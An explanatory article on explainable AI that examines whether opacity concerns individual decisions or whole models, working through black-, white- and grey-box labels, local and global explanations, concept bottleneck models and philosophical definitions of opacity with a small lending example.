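# Whether opacity in explainable AI concerns individual decisions or the whole model

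## Models, decisions and the black-box, white-box and grey-box labels

Explainable artificial intelligence, or XAI, is the branch of computer science that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable. Most of the systems it studies come from machine learning, in which software fits rules to data instead of engineers writing them by hand. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay gives a learning program its records of past loans and gets back a kind of formula, called a model. A loan officer can sometimes understand that formula, but often nobody can, including the people who ran the program.

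A *black box* is a model whose workings people cannot understand. The standard example is a deep neural network, a long chain of numerical operations. Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, describe such networks as having hundreds of layers and millions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). A *white box*, or glass box, is a model that people can understand as it stands. The usual example is a small decision tree, a flowchart of tests that ends in an answer. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, found that researchers recognise only a small set of models as interpretable: trees, rules and linear models, which add up weighted inputs.

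A *grey box* falls between a black box and a white box. *Greybox XAI* (Bennetot, Franchi and colleagues, 2022) presents one that classifies images. A neural network turns the image into a description of recognisable parts, and a logistic regression (a weighted sum converted into a probability) picks the class from that description. A person can read how the parts led to the class, but not how the network found the parts.

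Authors disagree about where each label applies, and "black box" has a second meaning that often causes confusion. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that a company keeps secret. A lender can hide a formula simple enough to work out on paper, and a neural network can remain incomprehensible even after its owner has published all its parameters. Publishing a model removes the secrecy but not the complexity, which is the problem at issue when people argue about decisions and models.

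### The function and its value

A trained model is a function, which Guidotti and colleagues write as b. It takes a record x, made up of features such as income or age, and returns an answer, b(x). Another function, the learner, produces b from a set of past records with known answers. A person might therefore fail to understand the learning procedure, the model b, or the single decision b(x). A learner that runs once can produce a model that makes millions of decisions.

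"Decision" has a wide sense here. In their technical specification on explainability, the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2025) use it for any content a system produces from a given input to fulfil its task, such as a class label, a sentence or an image.

Someone who calls a system opaque may mean that they do not understand the function, or that they do not understand its value at one input. People apply labels like "black box" to the function, such as a neural network, rather than to a single output. But the complaints behind the labels are often about one output, such as a refused loan or an unexpected diagnosis. Guidotti and colleagues combine the two when they explain why b counts as a black box. Their reason is that humans cannot understand the reasoning behind the function and that the outcome gives no clue to why the system produced it. One of these conditions can hold without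 the other, and philosophers who define opacity do not all have the same one in mind.

### A lending model in two forms

Suppose a lender's model uses three yes/no features, coded 1 for yes and 0 for no: steady income (I), a guarantor (G) who promises to repay if the borrower does not, and a past default (D). The model approves anyone with a steady income or a guarantor, regardless of past defaults. These features allow only eight kinds of applicant, so the entire function fits in a small table.

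| Steady income (I) | Guarantor (G) | Decision if D = 0 | Decision if D = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | refuse | refuse |
| 0 | 1 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 0 | approve | approve |
| 1 | 1 | approve | approve |

One way to write this function is as a decision tree. Test G first, and approve if the applicant has a guarantor. Otherwise test I, approving those with a steady income and refusing those without. Another way is as a linear rule: approve if I + G is at least 1. With a weight for every feature, the rule is

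1·I + 1·G + 0·D ≥ 1

where the zero shows that defaults do not count. The tree and the rule agree on all eight kinds of applicant, so they are one function in two forms. A neural network with thousands of parameters could compute the same table, and hardly anyone would recognise it.

The form does affect what a reader takes away. Consider an applicant with a steady income and no guarantor. The steady income is enough for approval whatever the answer about the guarantor, but the path through the tree runs "no guarantor, steady income, approve", which suggests that both facts mattered. Izza, Ignatiev and Marques-Silva (2020), in *On Explaining Decision Trees*, use an abstract version of this case, a tree for "x₁ or x₂" with the input (0, 1), to show that a path can contain features the decision does not need. They look instead for a minimal *sufficient reason*, a set of feature values that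 fixes the output whatever the other features are, and from which no value can be dropped. Here it is the steady income alone (I = 1). If the lender had drawn the tree with I at the top, the path would have been "steady income, approve", though the function would have been the same.

Izza and colleagues found this redundancy outside invented examples, in a tree that a commercial package had learned from a well-known practice dataset about when to play tennis. On a humid, overcast day, the path included both conditions, but the overcast sky alone was enough to determine the decision.

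Suppose the lender refuses an applicant who has no steady income, no guarantor and one past default. She wants to know why, and probably what would change the decision. The table shows that the lender refused her because she had neither a steady income nor a guarantor, that either would have got her the loan, and that the default made no difference.

An auditor who wants to know whether the lender punishes people for old defaults cannot find out from the applicant's refusal alone. The auditor has to compare the last two columns of the table in every row, and finds them identical. Suppose a stricter lender also refuses everyone with a past default. Both lenders would refuse an applicant with a clean record but no income and no guarantor, and "no income and no guarantor" would be a correct and sufficient reason at both. The auditor could not tell from that one explanation which lender had given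 it, even though the two models disagree about three of the eight kinds of applicant.

### Local, global and post-hoc explanation

The refused applicant wants a *local explanation*, and the auditor wants a *global* one. ISO/IEC calls an explanation local if it describes how the model arrived at a single prediction, and global if it describes how the model arrives at its predictions generally. Its example of a global explanation is a list of the rules or features that determine the outputs. Guidotti and colleagues call a *model* globally interpretable only if people can follow the entire reasoning that leads to every possible outcome. A ranked list of important features would be a global explanation by the ISO/IEC definition, but it would not be nearly enough to make the model globally interpretable in Guidotti and colleagues' sense.

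*Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021), a survey for practitioners, applies "local" to explanations of one instance or of a group of nearby instances. In the lending example, "nearby" could mean applicants who differ in one feature. For the refused applicant, changing I or G turns the refusal into an approval and changing D does nothing, which matches the model as a whole. For an applicant who has both an income and a guarantor, no single change alters the decision. A local explanation that changes one feature at a time would show that no feature matters there, although the model does use income and guarantors, and only those.

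A *post-hoc explanation* is one that a separate method produces after training. It can be local or global, because the term concerns only how people obtain the explanation. Reading a path off the lender's tree is not post-hoc, because the path is part of the model. A neural network has no such path, so researchers often fit a *surrogate model*, a simpler model that imitates the original. The surrogate may imitate the original only near one input or across all inputs, as when researchers approximate a whole network with a single decision tree.

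Guidotti and colleagues treat these as different problems, which they call outcome explanation and model explanation. They measure how well an explanation imitates the model by *fidelity*, which is calculated like accuracy but with the original model's outputs in place of the true answers. Suppose an analyst offers "approve if I = 1" as a surrogate for the lender's model. It agrees with the original on six of the eight kinds of applicant and fails on the two with a guarantor but no income. If hardly any real applicants are like that, the surrogate's fidelity on the lender's records will be close to 100%, even though it ignores the guarantor. High fidelity therefore does not guarantee *faithfulness*, which is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes.

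### Lipton's three levels of transparency

Much of the later vocabulary comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a workshop paper by the computer scientist Zachary Lipton (2016). Lipton complained that researchers kept declaring models interpretable without saying what they meant. He distinguished transparency, an understanding of how the model works, from explanations that people add afterwards, and he divided transparency into three levels.

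*Simulatability* concerns the entire model. A model is simulatable if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. The lender's tree easily meets this standard. Simulatability depends more on a model's size than on its type. A deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules can be less transparent than a compact neural network, so in Lipton's view no type of model is inherently interpretable.

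He also noticed that simulatability may have two forms, one for the whole model and one for a single decision, because a tree's total size can grow much faster than the work of making one decision with it. A full tree with 20 yes/no tests on every path has 2²⁰ endpoints, a little over a million, but any one decision takes only 20 answers. A person could check a decision in a minute or two but couldn't hope to understand the whole tree. So even in the simplest kind of white box, understanding a decision is different from understanding the model.

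*Decomposability* requires each part of a model, including every input, parameter and calculation, to have an intuitive meaning. For example, a node in a medical decision tree might stand for "all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150". Lipton warned against trusting such meanings too far, since a weight that seems clear by itself can't be interpreted without considering the model's other features. The weight linking flu risk to vaccination, for instance, can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes features for old age, infancy or weak immunity.

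Lipton uses *algorithmic transparency* to mean transparency about the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model will reach a unique solution, even on data nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep networks had no comparable guarantee. If the lender refits its model every year, this knowledge gives some assurance about next year's model, but it does not explain why this year's applicant was refused.

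Later work uses "algorithmic transparency" to describe the trained model rather than its training. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues define it as the user's ability to understand the process by which the model gets from input to output, and *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) likewise describes a mathematical process from input to output that is open to scrutiny. Lipton's version is more useful, because the later one overlaps with the other two levels of transparency and leaves no term for understanding the learning algorithm.

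Barredo Arrieta and colleagues also nest the levels, so that every simulatable model is decomposable and every decomposable model is algorithmically transparent. This nesting fails on Lipton's definitions. If the lender renamed its features x₁, x₂ and x₃ and kept no record of what they stood for, anyone could still work through the tree by hand, so it would be simulatable. It would not be decomposable, because its parts would no longer mean anything to the reader.

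None of the three levels concerns a single decision as such. Lipton instead classed local explanations as post-hoc methods, along with written justifications and comparisons with similar cases.

### Contesting, correcting and approving

The difference matters in practice because people want explanations they can act on. Drawing on European rules that were new at the time, Lipton held that an explanation useful for contesting a decision has to rest on falsifiable propositions, and that there has to be a way to change the decision if they turn out false. "You have no steady income" is such a proposition. If the refused applicant produces her payslips, the lender corrects I from 0 to 1 and the refusal becomes an approval. Proving that the default on her record was a clerical mistake would not change the decision. But if her complaint is that the lender treats people like her worse than others,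 she is asking the auditor's question, and her own case will not settle it.

Finding errors usually means finding a pattern. Lipton retells the case of a model that predicted deaths from pneumonia and gave patients with asthma a lower risk. The data did show this, because hospitals had treated those patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed care most urgently would have withdrawn the treatment that kept them alive. An explanation of one patient's score might show that asthma had lowered it. Somebody would still have to realise that this held for asthma patients in general, and know enough medicine to see the danger.

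Approving a system for use also differs, because nobody yet knows which cases will come up. ISO/IEC advise that explanations of a system's characteristics and inner workings are more useful to a developer deciding whether to deploy it, while a loan applicant benefits more from explanations of the aspects she can understand and control. They accept that ease of understanding may take priority over faithfulness to the inner workings in an explanation for the applicant, which would make it poor evidence for an auditor. One person can need both kinds of explanation. In another of their examples, a judge must decide whether to use an automated bail-risk tool in upcoming cases and, later, how far to rely on the score it gives one defendant.

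## What surveys and taxonomies mean by the three labels

Engineers, software testers and cryptographers all classify systems as black, white or grey boxes, but each group defines the labels differently. Surveys of explainable AI borrowed the labels from several of these fields, and many of the surveys' definitions do not fit their own examples. The surveys are therefore better evidence of how researchers use the labels than of where the boundaries between them lie.

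### Four senses of the labels

In system identification, the branch of engineering that builds mathematical models of machines and processes from measurements, the label depends on how the model was built. A white-box model comes entirely from theory, such as the laws of motion. A black-box model comes from data, with no assumptions about the process that produced them. A grey-box model combines theory and data, as when an engineer writes down the equation for a cooling water tank and then estimates the heat-loss constant from measurements. By this standard, a decision tree learned from loan records is a black box no matter how easy it is to read, because nobody used a theory of lending to build it.

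Software testers use the labels to describe a tester's access to a program's internals. A black-box tester enters inputs and checks outputs, a white-box tester reads the source code, and a grey-box tester has partial knowledge, perhaps from design documents. Cryptographers classify attackers similarly. A black-box attacker can only submit messages and read the results, a grey-box attacker can also observe leaks, such as the power a chip draws while it works, and a white-box attacker has access to the entire implementation.

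Most XAI researchers are concerned with whether people can understand what a system does. But when they call a system a grey box, they often mean that it combines parts people can understand with parts they cannot.

One system can get a different colour in each sense:

| System | Origin | Access | Understanding | Composition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lending tree, learned from records and published | black | white | white | white |
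| Language model with published weights | black | white | black | black |
| Secret points-based scorecard, fitted to records | black | black | white | white |
| Large simulation built from physical laws, code published | white | white | black | white |

The language model is open, but people don't understand how it works. The scorecard might give 20 points for a steady income and 15 for a guarantor. A bank could teach it to a new clerk in five minutes but refuses to show it to applicants. Each equation in the simulation makes sense by itself, but no one could follow the millions of steps that lead to a result.

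Surveys tend to define the labels by whether someone can see a model's inner workings, but choose examples by whether people can understand those workings. Pintelas, Livieris and Pintelas (2020), in *A Grey-Box Ensemble Model Exploiting Black-Box Accuracy and White-Box Intrinsic Interpretability*, describe a black box as a model whose inner workings are not known, so that a software tester would know only its inputs and outputs. Their main example is the neural network, although a tester with access to the network can read every weight. Yue (2024), in *A Multimodal Conceptual Framework to Achieve Automated Software Evolution*, likewise traces the labels to whether an examiner knows the inner logic, and then lists large language models among the black boxes. Yue also cites a definition by Affenzeller and colleagues that includes both workings that are concealed and workings that are too complex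 to analyse.

Guidotti and colleagues shift between the senses too. Their abstract describes black boxes as systems that hide their internal logic from the user, while their formal definitions treat them as uninterpretable models. Some of their motivating cases concern secrecy. One is COMPAS, which scores a defendant's risk of reoffending by a method its maker keeps as a trade secret. Another is a study of 500,000 credit records in which 29% of consumers had scores at least fifty points apart at three American credit bureaus. Guidotti and colleagues infer that the bureaus either have very different undisclosed biases or score people rather arbitrarily. Seeing the formulas, which might be simple, would help considerably in determining which is true.

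Researchers who define the labels only by understanding still disagree about particular models. A random forest is a collection of decision trees, often hundreds, that vote. Pintelas and colleagues list random forests among the black boxes, along with support vector machines and boosting (which builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones). Herzog and Herzog (2024), in *Towards a potential paradigm shift in health data collection and analysis*, cite that paper but put boosting and random forests among the white boxes. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) places such models in between, as less interpretable than single trees but more interpretable than deep networks.

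All three positions are defensible because a person can read the individual trees in a forest but not the forest as a whole. In a forest of 500 trees with ten tests on each path, a patient person could check any one tree's vote. Checking one of the whole forest's decisions would take 5,000 tests and produce only a tally of votes, which hardly explains the decision.

### Four ways to open a black box

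People who agree that a system is a black box may want different things when they ask someone to explain it. Guidotti and colleagues sorted the research into four problems. Suppose the lender from the earlier example keeps a set of past records, D, and replaces its tree with a neural network, b, that gives the same answers.

| Problem | Starts from | Produces | For the lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model explanation | b and D | a readable model that imitates b as a whole | a tree that reproduces the network's answers |
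| Outcome explanation | b, D and one record x | reasons for the decision b(x) | "no steady income and no guarantor" |
| Inspection | b and D | a picture or text about b's behaviour | a chart of approvals with and without a past default |
| Transparent box design | D alone | a new model that people can understand | a tree learned from the loan records |

Guidotti and colleagues use "open the black box" to mean solving any one of these problems. A vendor could therefore truthfully claim to have opened the black box after solving only the outcome problem. A refused applicant would then learn the reasons for her refusal, but an auditor would learn nothing more about the lender's general policy.

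Transparent box design replaces the network with another model, such as a decision tree, rather than explaining the network itself. If the tree and the network disagree about some applicants, the tree cannot show why the network refused them. The definition also accepts a new model that is only locally comprehensible, so people might be able to follow a "transparent box" model's individual decisions without understanding the model as a whole.

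It is easy to read too much into the results of inspection. A common tool, the partial dependence plot, sets one feature to the same value for everybody and averages the model's outputs. If the eight kinds of applicant in the lending example are equally common, the lender approves 100% of them when everyone is given a steady income and 50% when nobody is. For past defaults the figure is 75% either way, so the plot is flat, which is accurate because defaults never affect this lender's decisions. But suppose another lender approves only applicants who have exactly one of the two features, a steady income or a past default. Its plot for defaults is also flat, at 50%, because the effects cancel out in the average, even though changing that feature would reverse every decision.

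Research communities also differ in whether they focus on decisions or models. Guidotti and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers mostly tried to describe how black boxes work, while data-mining researchers were more interested in explaining decisions, even without understanding how the systems work in general. They add that whether a proposal was global or local was only implicit in the papers they reviewed.

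### Labelling a model and labelling a method

The same colours also name explanation methods, according to the access each method needs. *Explainable artificial intelligence in breast cancer detection and risk prediction* (Ghasemi, Hashtarkhani and colleagues, 2024) calls a method *model-agnostic* if it works with any type of model and *model-specific* if it examines the internals of one type. LIME, a model-agnostic method, only needs to send the model altered inputs and record the outputs. Grad-CAM, which highlights the regions of an image that influenced a neural network, needs the network's internal gradients (measures of how much the output would change if a given part changed slightly).

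Grad-CAM is thus a white-box method for a black-box model. Here "white-box" means that the method has access to the model's internals, and "black-box" means that the model is hard to understand. LIME, a black-box method, could also explain a white-box model such as a small decision tree. Pintelas and colleagues describe post-hoc methods in general as unable to reach the model's inner structure, which is true of LIME but not of Grad-CAM.

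Access also has more than two levels. Guidotti and colleagues ask whether an investigator can query the system at will or has only a fixed set of past decisions, and whether the investigator knows all the features the system uses, though they leave both questions aside for lack of literature. Some methods also need data from outside the model. Permutation importance measures how much the errors grow when a feature's values are shuffled, so it requires the true answers. An outside auditor might have a medical model's weights but no patient records to run it on.

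Some methods have versions that need different levels of access to the model. SHAP, which divides credit for a prediction among the features, was the most popular method in the breast cancer studies that Ghasemi and colleagues reviewed. Of the 30 studies, 13 used SHAP, and nine of those applied it to XGBoost, a boosted-tree program. SHAP is model-agnostic in general, but a fast, exact version uses the structure of the trees, so a reader who knows only that a study used SHAP cannot tell how much access the study had to the model.

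### What counts as a grey box

Pintelas and colleagues define a grey box as any ensemble that contains both black-box and white-box models. This definition covers systems that have little in common. If a lender averaged the outputs of a neural network and a linear regression, the result would be a grey box, but nobody could fully explain any of its decisions because half of every score would come from the network. In the scheme that Pintelas and colleagues built, however, a white-box model makes the decisions.

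*An interpretable semi-supervised classifier using two different strategies for amended self-labeling* (2020) defines grey boxes as white boxes that serve as surrogates for black boxes trained earlier. A grey box is therefore almost the same as what Guidotti and colleagues' model explanation produces. They differ in which model the organisation uses to make decisions. If a decision tree only accompanies a neural network that is still making the decisions, the tree is an explanation and may be wrong about the network. That risk disappears when the tree replaces the network, because the tree is then the model making the decisions.

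Other definitions again depend on origin and access. Yue reports two of them: the ensemble, and a definition by Takeishi and Kalousis in which a deep neural network works together with a human-understandable model based on theory. Herzog and Herzog recommend grey boxes where precision, confidentiality and openness must be balanced, because a company can partly explain a proprietary algorithm without disclosing private details. In their sense, a model could become greyer if the company disclosed more about it, even if the model itself stayed the same.

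The broadest definition is in the review by Ghasemi and colleagues, who count every algorithm that learns from data as a grey box, even those they have just called black or white. Taken literally, this makes both the lender's tree and a large language model grey, and leaves nothing that learns from data to be black or white. In the same paragraph they write that grey boxes balance accuracy and explainability, which cannot be true of every algorithm that learns from data. Their citations suggest that they merged a claim about what a model contains with a claim about where it comes from. These include Pintelas and colleagues, who had written about any *ensemble* containing both black and white boxes, and a 2006 handbook of system identification, a field in which nearly every practical model mixes assumptions with data.

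### A black box that labels data for a white box

Pintelas and colleagues designed their scheme for situations where labelled examples are scarce, as when a hospital has many patient records but few confirmed diagnoses. It builds on Sengupta, Grau and colleagues (2016), in *Grey-Box Model*, who also used a more accurate black box to guide a white box that needs a lot of data. The procedure is as follows:

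1. Train a black box on the few labelled records.
2. Let it predict the labels of the unlabelled records.
3. Add its most confident predictions to the labelled set, as if they were true, and retrain it.
4. Repeat until a stopping condition is met.
5. Train a white box on the enlarged set and use only the white box from then on.

They tested this on six datasets from education, finance and medicine, with 10% to 50% of the records labelled. The grey box did better than a white box trained by the same procedure without a black box in most cases, mainly when few records had labels. At 40% and 50% the two performed about equally, and on one breast cancer dataset the plain white box sometimes did better. Compared with pure black boxes, the grey box did clearly worse on the two education datasets, better on a set of credit card applications and about the same on the other three. The datasets were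 small, one with only 116 people, so narrow differences don't mean much.

The final model for that smallest dataset was a tree that predicts breast cancer from blood tests and age. Pintelas and colleagues follow one person through it. The person is 51, which is above the tree's threshold of 37, has a HOMA value (a measure of insulin resistance) of no more than 2.36, and has a glucose level of 103, which is above the threshold of 91.5. The tree therefore predicts "patient". A reader can check each step and also read the rest of the tree, although such a path may include conditions unnecessary for the decision.

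The reader cannot find out why the tree has these thresholds, because many of the labels it learned from were a black box's guesses. If the black box mislabelled a group of patients, the tree may have turned the mistake into a clear rule. Pintelas and colleagues warn that this can happen when the initial labelled set is too small. The grey part is therefore the learning procedure, while the model and its decisions are both white if the tree is small.

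### A network that names parts

In Greybox XAI, Bennetot and colleagues' design, the black box still takes part in every decision. They tested it on about 1,500 photographs of monuments in four architectural styles, in which people had marked 15 kinds of feature, such as pointed arches and triangular pediments. A neural network assigns each pixel to one of these features or to the background. The system then keeps only a list of ones and zeros showing which features are present, so one pixel of pointed arch counts as much as 3,000 of them. A logistic regression multiplies the list by its weights and picks the style with the highest score.

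Greybox XAI classified 94.0% of the monuments correctly. Three opaque networks that predicted style directly from the image scored between 95.7% and 96.5%, and an older opaque network scored 83.1%. On a second dataset, of everyday objects and their parts, Greybox XAI scored 88.3%, compared with 90.1% to 90.9% for the three strong networks. It beat the previous best part-based explainable system on both datasets, by about four points on the monuments and six on the objects.

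Bennetot and colleagues also trained the logistic regression on features that people had marked, and it reached 97.7% accuracy, higher than any of the opaque networks. If the test images were comparable, most of the lost accuracy comes from the network's mistakes in spotting features, and very little comes from the readable logistic regression.

For any one photograph, a person can see that the system chose "Gothic" because it found a pointed arch and a trefoil arch, and can look up both weights. The person can also understand this half of the system as a whole, since 15 features and four styles make only 60 weights. The network that detects the features stays opaque. If it marked some pixels as a pointed arch because of the colour of the stone, the explanation would still list "pointed arch". A critic who disputes the style can therefore check which features the system found, but not why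 the network detected them.

### Concept bottleneck models and leakage

Greybox XAI is one of the *concept bottleneck models*, in which every decision passes through a layer of human-named concepts. In *CLIP-QDA*, Kazmierczak, Berthier and colleagues (2023) credit the term to a 2020 paper by Koh and colleagues. Early versions were laborious because people had to annotate each training image with its concepts. Kazmierczak and colleagues avoid this by using CLIP, a network trained on images paired with text, which can measure how well any phrase matches any image.

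An expert first writes a list of concepts, such as "pointy-eared". CLIP then gives the image a score for each one, and the scores form a list of numbers, z. For each class c, the system has calculated from training images how common the class is (p_c), the average scores of its members (μ_c) and how the scores vary together (Σ_c). It picks the class for which

p_c · N(z | μ_c, Σ_c)

is largest, where N is the bell-shaped normal distribution. With images of cats and cars, the scores for "pointy-eared" form two humps, a low one for cars and a high one for cats, and a new image belongs with whichever hump fits it better. Where real scores do follow this pattern, Kazmierczak and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the best concept bottleneck models based on CLIP.

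The explanations are both global and local. Global ones compare the distributions of the classes, and local ones show how an image's concept scores would have to change to alter its class. Both start from the scores, and the path from pixels to scores is as opaque as in Greybox XAI. Kazmierczak and colleagues also admit that the values CLIP produces are hard to interpret.

The part of the model that looks transparent can also give misleading explanations, a problem called *concept leakage* that researchers have found in trained concept bottleneck models. Suppose a model has to tell crows from sparrows using only the concept "has wings", which should be useless because both birds have them. If the network scores crows at about 0.91 and sparrows at about 0.94 because of differences in size or colour, a classifier trained on these scores can separate the birds almost perfectly with a threshold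 at 0.925. Its explanation will be "because of its wings", even though the difference in scores had nothing to do with wings.

CLIP-QDA is open to leakage because it calculates a separate average score for each class, which will pick up any consistent difference between classes, whatever its cause. Greybox XAI is better protected because it rounds each score to one or zero and its classifier learned from human annotations, so the classifier could not learn hidden patterns in the network's output. This protection requires people to annotate the images. With leakage, a person can repeat the classifier's arithmetic for a decision exactly and still be wrong about what the decision was based on.

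### Are darker boxes more accurate?

Many of these papers assume that more understandable models are less accurate. Vernon, Masuyama and Nojima (2024) give the usual version, that simpler and more comprehensible algorithms tend to perform worse, as a decision tree does compared with a random forest. Ghasemi and colleagues explain the trade-off by saying that white-box models can learn only linear associations, but this is wrong about decision trees. A tree with two levels of tests can pick out the applicants who have exactly one of two features, which no linear rule can do.

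*Complexity-Budgeted, Interaction-Aware Interpretable Model for Tabular Data* (July 2026) tests the claim on tabular data, the kind found in spreadsheets and loan records. It runs six methods on 40 datasets, 24 real and 16 synthetic. The important comparison is between two boosted-tree programs, LightGBM and XGBoost, and the explainable boosting machine (EBM), which researchers usually class as interpretable. An EBM learns a curve for each feature, and often a small table for some pairs of features, then adds up the values from them.

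| Method | Mean rank over 40 datasets (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| EBM | 2.75 |
| LightGBM | 2.80 |
| XGBoost | 3.20 |
| RuleFit | 3.85 |
| IAIML-A | 3.85 |
| IAIML-R | 4.55 |

The EBM had the best mean rank, but 2.75 against 2.80 is effectively a tie. With six methods and 40 datasets, a standard follow-up test would require a gap of about 1.2 before calling two of them different. Including synthetic data also helped the EBM. On the real datasets, LightGBM narrowly led with an AUC of 0.9094 against 0.9080, a difference that a lender would be unlikely to notice. AUC is the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

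Other results from 2026 on tabular data agree. *Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (2026) found that EBMs outranked XGBoost across a collection of regression datasets, where the task is to predict a number, although a gap remained between the interpretable models and the black boxes overall. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* reports that boosted trees generally beat deep neural networks on tabular data, so the most opaque models are usually not the best-performing black boxes there. It also gives the main exception, which is that models that add up separate effects lose accuracy when the answer depends on many features in combination.

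These results show that the trade-off is not a general law, as the 2018 paper against explaining black boxes for high-stakes decisions had already argued. Understandable models can still have drawbacks. IAIML-A and IAIML-R, the compact models introduced in the July comparison, trailed the top three by 0.6 to 1.4 points of AUC on average, and that paper describes its main result as a trade-off between compactness and performance. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* found that methods that explicitly optimise for sparse models took significantly longer to train.

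Whether the EBM counts as a winning white box depends on how "white" is defined. A person can see from any one of its curves how a feature such as age affects the score, and can explain a decision by listing what each feature added. But few people could keep the whole model in mind when it has dozens of features and pairs. The tabular evidence is therefore more encouraging for people who want readable parts and decisions they can break down by feature than for those who want a model small enough to work through by hand. For images, the figures for Greybox XAI suggest a real but modest loss of about two points.

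### What the labels lack as a measure

Herzog and Herzog come close to using the labels as a scale. Their table gives black boxes four plus signs for performance and one for transparency, and gives intrinsic white boxes two for performance and four for transparency. The plus signs have no unit, so nobody could check whether a given random forest should get three.

Some designs do come with a unit, the individual decision. Vernon and colleagues send easy inputs to a white box and difficult ones to a black box, and Wang and Lin, in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, also combine an interpretable model with a black box. *Learning Performance Maximizing Ensembles with Explainability Guarantees* defines the *explainability level* of such a system as the proportion of cases that the explainable model decides. An outsider can verify a level of 80%, but it means that the explainable model decides 80% of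 the cases, not that the system is 80% understood. The other 20% may be the borderline cases, whose subjects have the most reason to ask for an explanation. Someone whose case went to the white box may also want to know why it went there, which depends on the rule that divides the cases.

The labels also don't specify who must understand the model. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) treats opacity as relative to a person and distinguishes between AI developers, subject-matter experts and ordinary users. The same model can be a glass box to a developer who can trace its computations and a black box to a doctor who sees no medical sense in them. Guidotti and colleagues found that only a few of the papers they reviewed took users' expertise into account, and none measured how long people needed to understand an explanation.

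The labels also don't specify a model's size, although Lipton pointed out that size can matter more than type. The logistic regression in Greybox XAI has 60 weights. If it worked directly on colour images of 384 by 384 pixels, it would need 442,368 weights for each style, or nearly 1.8 million for all four. Both versions would count as white boxes in a taxonomy based on model type, but Bennetot and colleagues reject the larger one because of its size.

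Researchers use size as a rough measure of complexity, but they must choose what to count. For an ordered list of rules, where the first rule that fits a case decides it, Guidotti and colleagues describe counting either all the conditions in the list or the average number that a case passes through. Suppose a lender has 1,000 rules with three conditions each. The list contains 3,000 conditions, but if most applicants match one of the first five rules, a typical decision involves 15 at most. Guidotti and colleagues call the average perhaps the more honest figure, but add that it is really a measure of the explanation. It reflects how much a typical applicant must read to understand her decision, while an auditor must read the whole list. An applicant whose case falls through to rule 900 has almost as much to read as the auditor, because the reason for her decision includes the failure of all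 899 earlier rules.

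## Philosophical definitions of what is opaque

Philosophers disagree about what a person must fail to know about a model before something counts as opaque. Counting conditions shows how much there is to know, but does not settle this question. Most philosophers start from a definition that Humphreys (2009) proposed for scientific simulations in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*. Under this definition, a process is opaque to a person at a particular time if the person does not then know all of its *epistemically relevant elements*.

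Humphreys did not explain what makes an element relevant. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, suggests that an element is something like a step in the computation, and that it is relevant if the person can cite it to explain another step or the final output.

### One run or the whole procedure

Humphreys' definition makes opacity relative to a person and a time. The lender's small tree is opaque to a new clerk until she spends five minutes reading it, although the tree itself does not change. Humphreys also defined *essential* opacity, where a person's nature makes it impossible for them to learn all the relevant elements. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, takes this to refer to real limits on what people can process. A simulation could then be essentially opaque to every human being but not to an AI system, a possibility that Humphreys considered.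 According to Greif, Beisbart (2021) considers only humans and makes opacity a matter of degree, depending on how hard it is for people to understand why a process has its outcomes.

The definition applies to a "process", which could mean one run of a program on one input or the whole procedure it follows for every input. Humphreys seems to have had both in mind. A review of his 2004 book *Extending Ourselves* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives two circumstances in which opacity arises: when a computation is too fast for people to follow in detail, which concerns a single run, and when no explicit algorithm links inputs to outputs, which concerns the whole procedure. A 2026 post on the blog Crooked Timber paraphrases Humphreys's opacity as an inability to survey the steps from a known input to a known output in time to be useful, which describes a single run.

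Someone who has traced one applicant through the earlier example of a full decision tree, with 20 yes/no tests on every path, knows every step of that run but only 20 of the procedure's 1,048,575 tests. The procedure is therefore opaque to her even though the run is transparent.

Durán and Formanek later revised the definition so that a process is opaque to people who cannot survey all the steps of its *justification*. Müller (2025) endorses this version in *Deep opacity in AI*. It brings the definition closer to single decisions, because people who ask a bank for a justification usually want one for a particular refusal. Müller argues that someone refused a credit card wants good reasons as well as causes. A bank could know every calculation behind a refusal and still have no good reason for it.

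### Creel's three forms of transparency

Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, distinguishes three kinds of knowledge about a computer system. *Functional transparency* is knowledge of the algorithm, the high-level rules by which the system turns inputs into outputs. *Structural transparency* is knowledge of how the program's code carries out that algorithm. *Run transparency* is knowledge of what happened in one particular run of the program, including the hardware and data involved. Creel considers only opacity to skilled makers and users, so she leaves out opacity caused by secrecy or lack of training.

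Even a program written by people can lack functional transparency. Climate scientists build large models by adding modules for oceans, clouds and ice, then patching the code until the parts work together. The patches have no basis in theory, and after enough of them it can be hard to say what rules the model follows as a whole. Cosmologists used two software packages that lacked structural transparency to calculate the same function. They knew what the packages were supposed to compute, but nobody noticed certain errors in the code until a team on the Dark Energy Survey compared the packages' results.

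Creel argues that none of the three forms guarantees another. In one of her examples, a balloon carries a telescope high into the atmosphere, where cosmic rays can flip a stored bit. Suppose this happened in the lender's computer and changed an applicant's G from 1 to 0. The applicant has a guarantor but no steady income, so the computer refuses her when it should have approved her. The lender's staff know the rule and the code perfectly, but neither explains the refusal, so they have functional transparency without run transparency.

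The reverse, run transparency without functional transparency, can happen with a neural network. If its engineers have logged the image, the weights, the state of the hardware and the response of every neuron, they know exactly what happened in that run. According to Creel, someone who had traced every neuron's response would still not know why the network classified the image correctly or how much each neuron contributed. For all but the smallest networks, it would also be hard to predict the result for a new image without tracing each step again.

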